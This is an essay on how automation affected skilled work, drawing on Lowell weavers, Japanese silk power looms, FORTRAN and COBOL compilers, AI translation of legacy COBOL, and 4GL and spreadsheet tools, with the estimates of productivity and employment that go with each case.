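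The clearest evidence of this learning comes from Lowell, Massachusetts, a centre of the early American cotton industry. During a depression in 1842, the mills gave each weaver three looms instead of two. Bessen studied monthly payroll records for a 144-loom weaving room at the Lawrence Company. The weavers could not keep up at first, so managers slowed the looms by about 15 per cent. Output per loom took about a year and a half to return to roughly its old level.

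Between 1835 and 1855, the average number of looms per weaver in this room rose from 1.84 to 3.43. Each loom's output fell only slightly, from 3.9 to 3.8 yards an hour, so output per weaver rose by about 80 per cent. The company used the same looms throughout. Historians have found only two technical improvements that might have helped, an automatic adjustment of the warp's tension and a better machine for preparing the cotton. Bessen estimates that together they raised output by no more than 7 per cent.

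*Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (Bessen 2003) describes the weavers in Lowell before 1842 as mostly literate farm girls from old New England families who came to work there temporarily. Afterwards, the mills increasingly hired local residents, including Irish immigrants and people who could not read. Literate workers learned faster, but local workers stayed longer, and the advantage of literacy shrank over time.

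Staying longer mattered because training had become more expensive. By Bessen's estimate, a mill lost about 2,800 yards of cloth while a beginner learned to mind two looms, and 10,500 yards while she learned to mind three. The mill could recover this loss only if she stayed. The price of cloth had also fallen relative to wages by 1842, so the lost output cost less and the labour saved was worth more. Bessen calculates that a third loom would have been unprofitable earlier.

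Some historians argue that mill owners exploited weavers by simply forcing them to work harder, and that immigrants were less able to resist. The change in hiring cannot explain what happened in 1842, because 95 per cent of the weavers who accepted the third loom were still literate New Englanders. Bessen also notes that the company did not cut its piece rates until August. If effort had been all that mattered, output per weaver should have been highest in June and July, when extra cloth paid best. Instead it showed no clear trend until it rose in early 1844. This is good evidence that the weavers had to learn something, but Bessen accepts that they may well have worked harder too.

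In *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012), the published version of the 2008 paper, Bessen concludes that better workers account for much of the growth in output per hour and most of the labour-saving bias, which is the tendency of new methods to save more labour than machinery. Inventions were also important. In the 2008 version, he attributes about 2.1 percentage points of the century's 3.2 per cent annual growth in labour productivity to inventions and similar changes, and 1.0 to learning. Inventions made each loom faster and more reliable, while learning did more to let one person run several.

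### How long weavers waited for better pay

The Lowell weavers gained little from their new skill at first. By early 1843 the company had cut its piece rates by 28 per cent. A weaver with three looms running 15 per cent slower than before would then have earned about 8 per cent less than she had with two. Once the looms were back at full speed, she would have earned about 8 per cent more than she had with two, while weaving 50 per cent more cloth.

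The longer record is similar. Weavers' hourly pay rose by only 9.6 per cent between 1835 and 1855, while output per weaver rose by about 80 per cent. Over the same period, wages rose by 23 per cent for unskilled men, who had learned no new trade.

Bessen (2011), in *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, finds that weavers' wages eventually rose and inequality fell. In his 2015 article he dates a sharp rise relative to other workers' pay to the late nineteenth century, more than forty years after the power loom reached American mills. His explanation is that factory wages stagnated until technical skills and training became standardised. He illustrates this with modern graphic designers. If every employer uses different methods, what a worker learns in one job is worth little to the next employer, who has no reason to offer more for it. Many of the women who had struggled with a third loom in 1842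 had probably left the mills before weavers' pay rose.

An individual worker could benefit from experience much sooner, because piece rates paid her for what she produced. Leunig (2003), in *Piece rates and learning*, studied women who minded spinning machines at a mill in Holyoke, Massachusetts, between 1903 and 1912. Their average earnings rose from 9 to 12 cents an hour over the first two years and then levelled off. Earnings also rose within groups of workers who stayed for the same length of time, and workers who started well did not stay longer than the rest. These findings suggest that the average did not rise simply because the slowest workers left.

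This mill was willing to hire almost anyone, even though spinners had to learn on the job. Its managers could replace one experienced spinner with two beginners, each with half the machines and half the pay, so the yarn cost no more to make. Leunig doubts that this would have worked for the farm girls of early Lowell, who lived away from home and needed reasonable pay from the start.

### Power looms in Japanese silk factories

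The Lowell payrolls cover a mill that already had power looms. *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Market Dynamics* (Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu, 2025) examines what happened when silk-weaving factories in Japan's Fukui Prefecture replaced their handlooms. Fukui produced over half of Japan's habutae, a plain silk mostly sold abroad. It had almost no power looms in 1905 and more than 7,000 by 1914. Nearly half of its weavers already worked in factories with at least ten workers before the new looms spread, which makes the effect of the machine easier to separate from the effect of moving into a factory than it is in Britain.

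Young women did most of the weaving, each at her own handloom. When they moved to power looms, each tended two or more machines and produced two to three times as much. They supplied thread, knotted broken ends and watched for faults. Men made up less than a tenth of the workforce and mostly did engineering work, such as setting up and repairing machinery. Children prepared materials until they were old enough to weave.

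The researchers used official yearbooks to follow 1,317 factories from 1904 to 1914. They compared factories that adopted power looms with others in the same town or village that had not, before and after the change. Anything that affected a whole town equally, such as a bad year for silk exports, therefore does not affect the comparison. Before adoption, employment and pay had followed similar trends in both groups, which makes it more likely that the looms caused the later differences.

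Factories that adopted power looms soon employed about 50 per cent more men than they otherwise would have. They had employed few men before, so this meant one or two extra mechanics per factory. They employed an average of about 21 women, and that number did not change relative to neighbouring factories. Daily pay rose by about 10 per cent for both women and men, but not for children, and the working day stayed at a little over 11 hours.

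The women's old skills were still useful. In 1913 a Japanese writer observed that reconnecting broken silk threads took great dexterity, and that workers trained on handlooms adapted better to power looms. But most of the financial gain went to their employers, who paid power-loom weavers about half as much per piece of cloth as handloom weavers. Kawaguchi and colleagues attribute this to the employers' power over a local workforce. Most of the women came from nearby farming families, many had contracts that tied them to a factory for a set period, and factory owners formed associations to stop one another from poaching workers.

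### How the adopters kept their women while the industry lost them

Across the industry, women's employment fell by 20 to 30 per cent as power looms spread. *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Local Labor Market* (Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu, 2024), an earlier version of the study, compared whole towns and villages. Mechanisation reduced women's employment there by 19 per cent, or by 32 per cent excluding new factories that opened with power looms.

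The lost jobs were mainly in factories that closed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a village has five factories with 20 women each. Two install power looms and keep all their workers, and one of the other three shuts down. Comparing the adopters with the other surviving factories shows no job losses, even though the village's factories now employ 80 women instead of 100.

This is close to what the 2025 study found. Towns and villages had about five silk factories each before power looms arrived, and full adoption was associated with a net loss of about one. But something else, such as rising local wages, could have both encouraged owners to buy power looms and driven other factories out of business. To isolate the effect of the looms, the researchers also used the opening of four electricity stations, whose timing depended partly on construction delays. This raised the estimated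 loss to between two and three factories.

Where power looms had spread, the factories that closed tended to have low wages and low productivity. Elsewhere, factories that closed paid much the same as those that survived. Power-loom factories made more uniform, higher-grade silk and offered better pay for less tiring work, so handloom factories risked losing both customers and weavers. Women at handloom factories may have been at greater risk when a competitor adopted power looms than when their own employer did.

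The yearbooks give only the number of workers in each factory, so they don't show whether women from the closed factories found work at the power looms, or whether factories with a steady headcount kept the same women. In 1901 more than nine in ten women in Japan's weaving factories had been in their jobs for less than five years, and many left to marry. A factory could therefore have replaced most of its weavers between 1905 and 1914 without dismissing anyone.

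## FORTRAN and COBOL

Programmers began to automate their own work when programming had been a paid trade for only a few years. Their most important tools were the compilers for FORTRAN, a language of formulas for scientists and engineers, and COBOL, a language of English-like sentences for business. Writing machine instructions had been a large part of the job, and the compilers now did most of it. The number of programmers still grew enormously between 1960 and 1980, though cheaper computers explain some of that growth.

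### Coding by hand

Each type of computer has its own instructions. On the IBM 704, a large scientific computer announced in 1954, an instruction consisted mainly of an operation, such as "add", and the address of a number in memory. Suppose a programmer wanted to multiply an hourly rate by the hours worked and then add a bonus. Here is one way to do it, with invented addresses. The numbers are in octal (base 8).

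| What the machine does | Assembly code | Machine instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the hourly rate | LDQ RATE | 0560 00 0 01000 |
| Multiplies it by the hours | FMP HOURS | 0260 00 0 01001 |
| Adds the bonus | FAD BONUS | 0300 00 0 01002 |
| Stores the result as the pay | STO PAY | 0601 00 0 01003 |

Anyone who worked with the raw numbers had to keep a list of what each address held. Assembly code replaced the numbers with short names, and a program called an assembler turned the names back into numbers. The result was easier to read, but the programmer still had to spell out every step the machine took. In FORTRAN the whole calculation is one line:

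`PAY = RATE*HOURS + BONUS`

Repetition was harder to code by hand. To add up a thousand numbers, the programmer had to make the machine move to the next address after each addition, keep count, and jump back until it had finished. If the count was out by one, the machine produced a wrong total without warning. In FORTRAN, a single DO statement gave the first and last values of the count, and the compiler worked out the addresses and jumps and decided where in memory to keep everything. On average, each FORTRAN statement replaced about seven machine instructions.

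### The promise of 1954

In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, John Backus (1981) recalls that a computer centre in the early 1950s usually spent at least as much on its programmers as on its computer. Debugging (finding and correcting errors) also took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three-quarters of a centre's costs, and that share would rise as computers got cheaper. This was one of the main reasons Backus, then a programmer at IBM, proposed FORTRAN to his manager in late 1953.

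Other people had already built tools for what they called automatic programming, but most made programs run five or ten times more slowly. Many programmers concluded that nobody could automate the writing of efficient programs. Exaggerated publicity had also made them suspicious. According to Backus, some enthusiasts advertised systems as having "almost human abilities" to understand users, when the systems really did clerical tasks, and did them awkwardly.

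IBM set out its plan for FORTRAN in a preliminary report in November 1954. IBM promised programs that would run about as fast as hand-coded ones, and wrote that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". The report also broke down each dollar spent on solving an average problem. Analysis and programming, which at that time meant working out how the computer should solve the problem, cost a little less than 25 cents. The staff who coded and debugged the program cost a little more than 25 cents. Machine time cost about 25 cents for debugging and about the same for running the finished program.

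Eliminating coding and debugging would remove the two middle quarters of the cost, so IBM promised to solve problems for less than half the cost. It also expected each computer to do nearly twice as much useful work, because debugging would no longer occupy half its time, and many more people to be able to use the 704 without expensive training. People would still have to do the work in the first quarter, which was figuring out how to solve the problem.

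Backus's team told customers in late 1954 and early 1955 that the FORTRAN compiler would be ready in about six months, and they kept giving that estimate until they finished it in April 1957. The compiler contained about 25,000 instructions and took some 18 person-years.

### What FORTRAN saved

Eighteen months after FORTRAN's release, Backus reported in *Automatic Programming* (1958) that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much to produce in FORTRAN as in assembly code. The figure came from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records of staff time and machine time. FORTRAN and hand-coded programs for the same job were about the same length and ran at about the same speed, so the comparison is reasonable. But it comes from a single company, which may have used FORTRAN for the jobs that suited it best. Most other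 users of the 704 could not say accurately what their programming cost.

We can estimate the effect on total cost by combining this figure with IBM's four quarters. We assume that each quarter was exactly 25 cents, and that FORTRAN cut both middle quarters by a factor of four and changed nothing else.

| Cost of solving a problem (cents) | By hand | Promised in 1954 | With a four-to-one saving |
|---|---|---|---|
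| Analysis and programming | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Staff coding and debugging | 25 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Machine time for debugging | 25 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Running the program | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 62.5 |

The total falls by 37.5 per cent, even though FORTRAN made coding and debugging 75 per cent cheaper. A perfect compiler that made them free would save only another 12.5 cents, because the other two quarters of the original total would still cost 50 cents.

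Backus gave a wider range, putting programming and debugging at a half to three-quarters of total cost. Cutting that expense to a quarter of its former level would bring the total down to 62.5 per cent of the old cost if the share was a half, and to about 44 per cent if it was three-quarters. The second figure would more than fulfil IBM's promise. On IBM's own split, however, the share can reach three-quarters only if it includes analysis, the work of deciding how to solve a problem, which a compiler did not do.

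Under the same assumptions, staff cost 50 cents per problem before FORTRAN (25 for analysis and programming, 25 for coding and debugging) and 31.25 cents afterwards. If pay stayed the same, customers had to bring 60 per cent more problems to keep the same number of people employed.

Nobody would have tried some of the new problems before. Backus mentions a program to prove geometry theorems that he expected to need about 16,000 machine instructions but only 3,000 to 4,800 FORTRAN statements. Some people writing such programs thought the task would have been virtually impossible if they also had to deal with machine coding.

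FORTRAN spread quickly. By 1958 some sixty installations with 704s could use it, and it produced more than half of their new machine instructions. Programmers could still have written most of their lines by hand, because one FORTRAN statement could produce several instructions. If exactly half of the instructions came from FORTRAN and each statement produced seven, programmers would have written one FORTRAN statement for every seven instructions they wrote by hand, so only an eighth of their lines would have been FORTRAN. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code needs the same caution, since a tool's share of the code can be very different from its share of the work.

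Backus later admitted that the team had been "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging. They had expected so few errors that the first version did little to help programmers find them. The operator's manual included 32 pages of reasons why the machine might stop, many with the instruction to get off the machine and correct a formula. In April 1957 a group at a Westinghouse laboratory received what seems to have been an early copy, on punched cards without instructions. They guessed how to run it, and the compiler first reported a missing comma in their test program. It could detect errors like this, but not whether the programmer had chosen the wrong formula. After they added the comma, they got 28 pages of correct results.

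### What Hopper thought a compiler could not do

Grace Hopper, who directed programming research for the makers of the UNIVAC computer, was one of the strongest advocates of automatic programming, but she was careful about its limits. In *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, a talk at Louisiana State University, Hopper (1955) described three jobs. An analyst defined the problem, a programmer adapted it to a particular computer and drew detailed flow charts (diagrams of the steps), and a coder turned the flow charts into instructions.

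Hopper expected compilers to affect the coder most. She said automatic coding "may, someday, replace the coder or release him to become a programmer". Her team's A-2 compiler had produced some finished mathematical programs in three minutes, and she thought the time from flow chart to working program could fall from weeks to minutes. Her prediction was only about coders and left the other two occupations in place. It is easy to misread today because the names have changed, and the programmers in current US statistics are closer to Hopper's coders than to her programmers.

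Hopper warned her audience that compilers could not define a problem or adapt it to a computer, and that they "only eliminate the clerical part of the job". She said that walking up to a computer, telling it to write the payroll cheques and pushing a button still belonged to "the science-fiction future".

Her reason was that business terms do not have fixed meanings. The sine of an angle is the same everywhere, so one tested piece of code can serve every mathematician. But "gross pay" would probably need different code in every organisation, because each has its own rules about overtime, bonuses and shifts. Someone had to find out these rules before anyone could program them.

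Hopper also thought there was much less clerical work to save than IBM did. She estimated that coding and debugging took 15 per cent of the time needed to prepare a program, with the rest spent on defining the problem, analysis and programming. IBM's 1954 report put coding and debugging at more than three-quarters of the total time needed to solve a problem. If a compiler made coding and debugging ten times as fast, the total would fall by about two-thirds on IBM's figure, but preparation time would fall by only 13.5 per cent on Hopper's.

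The two estimates cover slightly different periods, and Hopper may have been thinking of business problems and IBM of scientific ones. Neither Hopper nor IBM explains where the figures came from. Still, the gap is so wide that people who agreed completely about what a compiler did could disagree about whether it would transform programming.

### How COBOL began

Hopper predicted in the same talk that there would eventually be at least two common kinds of language, one close to mathematical notation and one close to plain English. FORTRAN soon provided the mathematical kind. By 1959 several companies had their own business languages, but a program written for one manufacturer's computer would not run on another's.

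Writing programs and moving them to new hardware was expensive for large customers. Press's *Developing COBOL* cites a 1959 survey which found that programming cost an average data-processing installation $800,000, and that translating the programs for new hardware would cost about $600,000 more. The US Department of Defense had 225 computers and 175 on order, and had spent over $200 million on programs for them.

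Mary Hawes of the computer maker Burroughs proposed that the industry develop a common language. After a meeting at the University of Pennsylvania in April 1959, the Department of Defense agreed to sponsor the work. About 40 people from government, computer manufacturers and their customers met at the Pentagon on 28 and 29 May. According to the Centre for Computing History's *COBOL is introduced*, they decided to set up three committees, for the short, intermediate and long range. The short-range committee was to specify a language, and six of its members finished a draft that November, drawing on existing languages, especially Hopper's FLOW-MATIC.

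Some of those involved doubted that COBOL would survive its first year. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 28th* recounts that Howard Bromberg, one of the designers, had a tombstone made for it. But the Department of Defense used its buying power to make manufacturers support the language. The project also met its main technical aim early. According to *The Relationship Between COBOL And Comp Sci*, a 2017 talk, the same COBOL program ran on two different makes of computer in December 1960.

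### Who was supposed to write it

Later writers often say that COBOL was meant to let managers write their own programs. The people who designed and sold it in fact had three more modest goals:

- **Portability:** the same program should run on different makes of computer.
- **Readability:** people who were not programmers should be able to follow a program.
- **Easier programming:** beginners should be able to write one.

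Jean Sammet, one of COBOL's designers, writes in her history of the language, extracted in XPUB's *Materials*, that the committee intended and expected novice programmers to use COBOL and management to read it. She admits that they concentrated on making it easy to read and gave little thought to making it easy to learn. They also never set any test of readability.

IBM's sales literature was similar. *COBOL General Information* (1961) tells customers they can direct a computer with sentences that read like English. *COBOL Program Fundamentals* (1967) describes good COBOL programs as easy for non-programmers to read. Neither manual promises that customers can do without programmers, though a manager might easily have taken such language that way.

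The stronger claim, that programmers would disappear, came from people further from the work. In a 1960 essay on the future of management, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that the programmer's occupation was far more likely to become extinct than to produce a powerful elite, as computers increasingly programmed themselves. He was not writing about COBOL in particular, and he expected computers, not managers who had learned to code, to replace programmers. The enthusiasts Backus complained about made a similar promise when they advertised systems with nearly human understanding.

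FORTRAN was arguably better suited to amateurs than COBOL. It was designed partly to let scientists and engineers write their own programs, and they already knew both the problem and the mathematical notation that FORTRAN used. Managers also knew their business problems, but COBOL's English-like sentences helped them much less with the rest of programming.

### What a COBOL sentence leaves out

A typical COBOL statement, quoted on the website Achint, is

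`MULTIPLY HOURLY-RATE BY HOURS-WORKED GIVING GROSS-PAY.`

Any manager could explain roughly what this sentence does, but writing it correctly, or even checking it, requires knowing several things that are not in it.

The Data Division, a separate part of the program, sets how many digits each item can hold. Someone who earns $2.35 an hour and works 41.5 hours is owed exactly $97.525. If GROSS-PAY has two decimal places, the computer drops the last digit and pays $97.52, unless the programmer adds the word ROUNDED to make it $97.53. If the Data Division allows only two digits for whole dollars, someone who works 45 hours and is owed $105.75 may be paid $5.75, because the computer drops the first digit.

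The sentence also omits overtime. An employee who gets time and a half after 40 hours should receive pay for 42.25 hours, or about $99.29, not $97.52. Whoever wrote the sentence got the English and the arithmetic right but did not know, or forgot, how the company pays people.

A whole payroll program also has to read the right file, cope with missing records, and handle taxes and employees who leave halfway through the month. In early COBOL, every part of a program could change any named item, so two programmers who used the same name for different things could ruin each other's results. A full stop ended an IF statement, so a misplaced one could change what the program did, and readers often missed it.

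Shneiderman, in *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science* (1985), writes that COBOL's designers apparently expected the use of English to let managers read programs. He considers understanding what a program means at least as hard as understanding its notation. He also criticises academics who looked down on business programming. One textbook described problems such as payroll as relatively simple, and he thinks nobody who has written a serious payroll program would believe that.

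Most of the people who ended up writing COBOL were professional programmers. Shneiderman credits the language with creating a large community of them and greatly expanding business computing. These programmers could take their knowledge, and often their programs, from one employer to another. Bessen argues that factory weavers' pay rose only once their skills had become standardised in this way. That took decades in weaving but only a few years with COBOL, so COBOL may have helped programmers' pay much sooner.

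### How many programmers there were

The best counts for these years come from the US census and the government's monthly survey of households. *Occupational winners and losers* (1982), by Leon, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, brings them together.

| Occupation | 1960 | 1972 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer specialists | 12,142 | 273,000 | 584,000 |
| Programmers | – | 186,000 | 341,000 |
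| Systems analysts | – | 74,000 | 201,000 |

Computer specialists were mainly programmers and systems analysts. The analysts studied an organisation's needs and designed systems to meet them. The table leaves out computer operators, who ran the machines. Their number grew from 196,000 in 1972 to 522,000 in 1980.

The figure for 1960 is the least reliable. It comes from a census, while the later figures come from the household survey, and Leon begins her comparison in 1972 because earlier data do not use the same definitions for every occupation. In 1960 many people who wrote programs probably gave their occupation as mathematician, engineer or clerk. But undercounting could explain only part of the growth. Even if the census had missed three out of every four computer specialists, their number would have risen more than fivefold by 1972.

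The figures for 1972 to 1980 are comparable, although they rely on people's descriptions of their own jobs. The number of programmers rose by 83 per cent and systems analysts by 172 per cent, while total employment rose by 19 per cent. Systems analysts increased from 28 to 37 per cent of the two groups combined. We would expect this shift from Hopper's account, since compilers saved time on coding but not on analysis. Employers may also have given the better title to people doing much the same work.

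By these numbers, the end-of-programming prediction was wrong about employment in this period, but they do not show that compilers created the jobs. Leon attributes much of the growth to better and cheaper computers, which firms in more industries could now afford. Every new computer needed programs. If everyone had kept writing assembly code, demand for programmers might have been even greater for a time, until employers ran out of people who could do it or gave up on projects that cost too much. Compilers and cheap hardware arrived together, so nobody can separate their effects with these counts.

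Newcomers could enter programming. At least 155,000 of the 341,000 programmers in 1980, or 45 per cent, had not been programmers in 1972. Women's share of computer specialists' jobs rose from 17 to 26 per cent over the same eight years.

It is less clear what became of the people who had learned to code by hand. Some had no need to change at first, because programmers at sites with FORTRAN still wrote nearly half of their instructions without it in 1958. An experimental version of FORTRAN let programmers mix machine instructions with formulas. Hand coders also had an advantage over cottage weavers, because the new jobs were usually in the same offices and still included the hardest part of the old job, working out what the machine should do.

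### Why old COBOL still needs programmers

Before portable languages, owners who switched to a new type of computer often had to rewrite or abandon their old programs. COBOL allowed programs to outlive the machines they first ran on. The committee that designed COBOL did not expect it to last long, but businesses kept their COBOL programs because they worked, and updated them whenever taxes, products or laws changed.

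This gradually created a new kind of work, maintaining existing programs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company writes 100 programs a year, keeps them all, and each year spends 5 per cent of the original effort on maintaining each one. After 20 years it has 2,000 programs, and maintaining them takes as much work as writing 100 new ones. From then on, maintenance takes more work than new development. A tool that makes programs less work to write can therefore increase the total amount of programming, both because people write more programs and because they have to maintain them for as long as they keep them.

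Maintenance is also hard to hand over. After decades of changes, the only complete record of how a bank calculates interest may be the program that does it, and the people who wrote that program have usually left. Any part of an old program may change data that another part relies on, so a small correction can affect distant parts of the program. As early as 1985, Shneiderman wrote that organisations had enormous and valuable libraries of COBOL but lacked good tools for searching, interpreting and modifying them.

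The best-known result was the year 2000 problem. Many programmers had saved space by storing only the last two digits of the year, so their programs could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s employers had to search old code, much of it in COBOL, and correct every place where this mattered. In April 2020, when the pandemic overwhelmed New Jersey's system for unemployment claims, the governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL.

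### AI translation of COBOL

For decades, organizations with old COBOL programs usually had to pay people to maintain them or pay more people to replace them. AI has made replacement cheaper. In 2023 IBM announced an AI assistant that converts COBOL to Java, a newer and more widely known language. In 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley reported that a tool it had built on OpenAI's models had processed nine million lines of old code in several languages that year, saving its developers about 280,000 hours. The tool mainly described the code in plain English, and developers used the descriptions to write the new programs.

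In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code could do much of the slow work of mapping an old COBOL system before conversion, such as finding which programs depend on one another. IBM, which makes the large computers that run much of the world's COBOL, lost about 13 per cent of its market value that day. The fall is good evidence of what investors expected, but not of how many systems anyone had converted. Morgan Stanley's figure is stronger evidence because it describes work on real code, but it is the bank's own estimate of time saved and does not measure how many old systems the bank was able to switch off.

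In one respect, converting old code suits AI better than writing new software. The old program already produces an output for any input, so developers can run the old and new versions on the same records and compare the results automatically. Coding agents can correct most of the differences without help.

Some differences need a decision, however. Suppose the old payroll program drops the half cent and pays $97.52, while the Java version rounds it up and pays $97.53. The old result might be a mistake that nobody noticed in 1965, or it might follow a rule in a union contract. If it is a mistake, the company has to decide whether to correct it and whether it owes anyone money. An AI system can find the discrepancy and search the files for a reason, but if the reason was never written down, somebody has to ask the payroll department.

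## Fourth-generation languages and spreadsheets

By 1980 companies wanted far more software than their COBOL programmers could write. EDP Analyzer's *'Programming' by End Users* (1981), a report for data-processing managers, describes office staff who waited months or years for a program and a shortage of programmers that had raised their salaries and turnover. Suppliers offered fourth-generation languages (4GLs) as the remedy. In a 4GL, users describe the report, form or query they want, and the tool produces the program. The 4GLs attracted most of the predictions, but the spreadsheet did more to turn office workers into programmers.

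### Martin's answer to the backlog

Managers called the queue of unbuilt systems the backlog, but the real demand was larger. *The Effective Use of System Building Tools* (Butler Cox Foundation, 1985) found that many users never asked for what they needed, because they assumed it would take too long or cost too much.

In *Application Development Without Programmers* (1981), the British computer consultant James Martin proposed that users build many of their own applications with the new languages. Willison (2025) reproduces part of the preface, in which Martin argues that computers had become cheaper than people. He wrote that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking so fast that most computers "will have to work at least in part without programmers".

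This forecast is much weaker than the book's title. A hypothetical company that went from one computer and ten programmers to twenty computers and forty programmers would have two programmers per computer instead of ten, but it would employ four times as many programmers. Martin was predicting a shortage of programmers, which is nearly the opposite of predicting that nobody would need them.

Some organisations were already doing what Martin recommended. At the American Society of Corporate Secretaries, which had a staff of 13, an administrator set up the membership files himself. Dart Industries, the owner of Tupperware, taught about 25 people to use a 4GL called FOCUS in a course of three mornings and an afternoon. At the publisher Scholastic, a vice-president built a system for analysing sales calls in less than a week, and thought conventional programming would have taken months. But the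 vice-president had once run the data-processing department, and Dart began with people who had some experience of computers. EDP Analyzer also warned that the backlog might grow, because users who got one program would want more.

### One report in two languages

Suppose a manager wants a list of customers who owe more than $500. In a typical 4GL the whole request might be:

```
USE CUSTOMERS
FIND BALANCE > 500
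PRINT NAME CITY BALANCE
```

The working part of a COBOL program for the same list is:

```
MAIN-LINE.
    OPEN INPUT CUSTOMER-FILE.
    PERFORM READ-CUSTOMER.
    PERFORM LIST-CUSTOMER UNTIL END-FLAG = "Y".
    CLOSE CUSTOMER-FILE.
    STOP RUN.
LIST-CUSTOMER.
    IF BALANCE > 500
        DISPLAY CUST-NAME CITY BALANCE.
    PERFORM READ-CUSTOMER.
READ-CUSTOMER.
    READ CUSTOMER-FILE AT END MOVE "Y" TO END-FLAG.
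```

The COBOL programmer has to open the file, fetch the customers one at a time, test each one and stop when there are none left. Without the last line of LIST-CUSTOMER, the program would test the first customer forever. The program also needs a description of the file, which takes more lines. A 4GL stores that description once for every report to use, and handles the opening, reading and stopping itself. COBOL is called a procedural language because the program sets out how to do the job, whereas most 4GLs are non-procedural, meaning that the user states only the result. A handbook from the US National Bureau of Standards, *Guide to the Selection and Use of Fourth Generation Languages* (Gray, 1986), similarly compares three lines of an imaginary 4GL with 19 lines of BASIC, a simple general-purpose language.

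Neither version settles whether the balance should include an invoice that the customer disputes. Somebody still has to know that, and the best argument for Martin's remedy was that a manager in the accounts department might know it better than a programmer.

A list like this is also the easiest case for a 4GL, because the tool's designers knew that people would want lists. They had not anticipated every company's rules for discounts or overtime. For such rules, many 4GLs provided commands for conditions and repetition, and anyone who used these commands was programming much as before.

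People never agreed on which tools counted as 4GLs. The market-research firm INPUT (1985) quotes a critic who complained that any supplier could claim to sell one, and that Martin's definition left out what a 4GL should be able to do. Martin defined a 4GL as a tool that should give results in a tenth of the time COBOL took. Because the tenfold gain was part of the definition, a tool that fell short of it did not count as a 4GL.

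### The Last One

In 1981, a small British company promised that its product would be the last program a human being would need to write. David James, who had learned BASIC on a three-day course, therefore called it The Last One. He had begun working toward it in 1974, when the computer maker Wang quoted a high price for changing a software package he had bought.

*The Last One* (Tebbutt, 1981), an article in the magazine Personal Computer World, describes how the program of the same name worked. The user built a flow chart by choosing steps from menus, such as taking input from the keyboard or jumping to another step. The Last One then prompted the user for anything the flow chart left out, such as which items to read and what arithmetic to do, and wrote the program in BASIC. Most of the programs Tebbutt saw were 100 to 200 lines long and took five or six minutes to generate. If the user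 later changed the layout of a file, The Last One rewrote every program that used that file.

The Last One could not design the program. Tebbutt described the code as "absolutely bug free", but explained that if a program gave the wrong results, the fault would be in the user's design. James hoped that a future version would ask users about their needs and do the designing itself. In Hopper's terms, The Last One replaced the coder but not the analyst or the programmer. It was also limited to what its menus could express, mainly reading, calculating and updating records in files. Versions for scientists or computer games were only an idea. *Development of The Last One* (Tebbutt, 1981) reports that James was by then working on the ninth version.

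Tebbutt, the most enthusiastic reviewer of The Last One, thought that coders would have to find other work, but that cheaper programs would expand the market and improve the prospects of computer professionals. The Last One soon faded, but he was right about employment.

### How much faster the new tools were

The most detailed field evidence comes from Butler Cox, whose consultants calculated productivity from about 30 installations in 1984 and 1985. They measured each system in function points, a scale devised at IBM that counts inputs, outputs, enquiries and files, weighted by complexity. A system of 1,000 function points would take 50,000 to 100,000 lines of COBOL. Counting function points instead of lines avoids penalising concise languages.

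With the advanced tools, developers usually produced between 1.5 and 7.5 function points per person-day. The size of the gain depends on which COBOL figure we compare this with. PL/1, in the table, is an IBM language of the same generation as COBOL.

| COBOL or PL/1 productivity (function points per person-day) | Gain at 1.5 | Gain at 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (average over the previous six or seven years) | 7.5 times | 37.5 times |
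| 0.35 (the consultants' assumption for 1985) | 4.3 times | 21 times |
| 1.5 (the best recorded) | none | 5 times |

The consultants Butler Cox used the middle row and reported gains of four to 20 times. The tenfold gain is well inside that range, but the three companies whose estimates they quote gained less. A British manufacturer and a Dutch insurer each estimated a sevenfold gain, and a French oil company estimated a fivefold gain.

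These figures probably overstate the advantage of the new tools. The two groups did different projects, and companies tended to use a 4GL where it worked best. Productivity with one tool, IBM's ADF, ranged from 0.2 to 15 function points a day. The consultants suspected that the highest figures came from carefully selected applications and knew that the lowest came from a highly unsuitable one.

At the Santa Fe Railway, two teams built equivalent systems for running a rail yard. Four people using a tool called Mapper took 17 months, or 68 person-months. Up to 20 programmers using assembly code took two years, or at most 480 person-months. The Mapper team also built several other functions in that time, and the railway eventually kept the Mapper system. The result is impressive, but assembly code was a much easier standard to beat than COBOL would have been.

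A more direct comparison gave mixed results. Misra and Jalics (1988), in *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, solved the same problem in COBOL and in two 4GLs for personal computers. Both 4GL programs were shorter than the COBOL one, but only the dBase III program took less time to develop; the PC/Focus program took more. The COBOL program clearly ran fastest. Mresse (1988), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, objected to the design of the experiment and to what he took to be its conclusion, that 4GLs had no advantage. Misra and Jalics replied that they had never suggested 4GLs were unnecessary. One problem is too few to judge 4GLs in general, but the PC/Focus result shows that a shorter program can take longer to write.

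One of the most common complaints about 4GLs was that their programs ran slowly. Some companies gave them up for this reason, while others bought bigger computers. After the bank Morgan Stanley adopted a 4GL called Natural as its standard, its computing power grew by more than 130 per cent a year for four years, or about 28-fold in total. The Butler Cox Foundation attributes most of this growth to new applications rather than to the inefficiency of the language.

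Fred Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's largest operating system, argued in *No Silver Bullet* that no single new tool would make software development ten times as productive within a decade. He thought many of the classic problems of software development came from the complexity of what software has to do, and that a better notation could not remove that complexity. As with FORTRAN, the work a tool doesn't do limits the total gain, and that work includes finding out what users want.

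A 4GL could come close to a tenfold gain on simple reports because it shortened this step too. At Scholastic, the sales manager looked at a draft report on the screen, asked for changes and saw them immediately. A large system with hundreds of special rules offered fewer such savings. Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools were meant to help with these larger systems. They let professionals draw designs on a screen, check them for inconsistencies and sometimes generate code from them. INPUT (1986) called systems development "the most automated of any office function", but doubted that all the new tools had improved performance.

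### More systems or fewer staff

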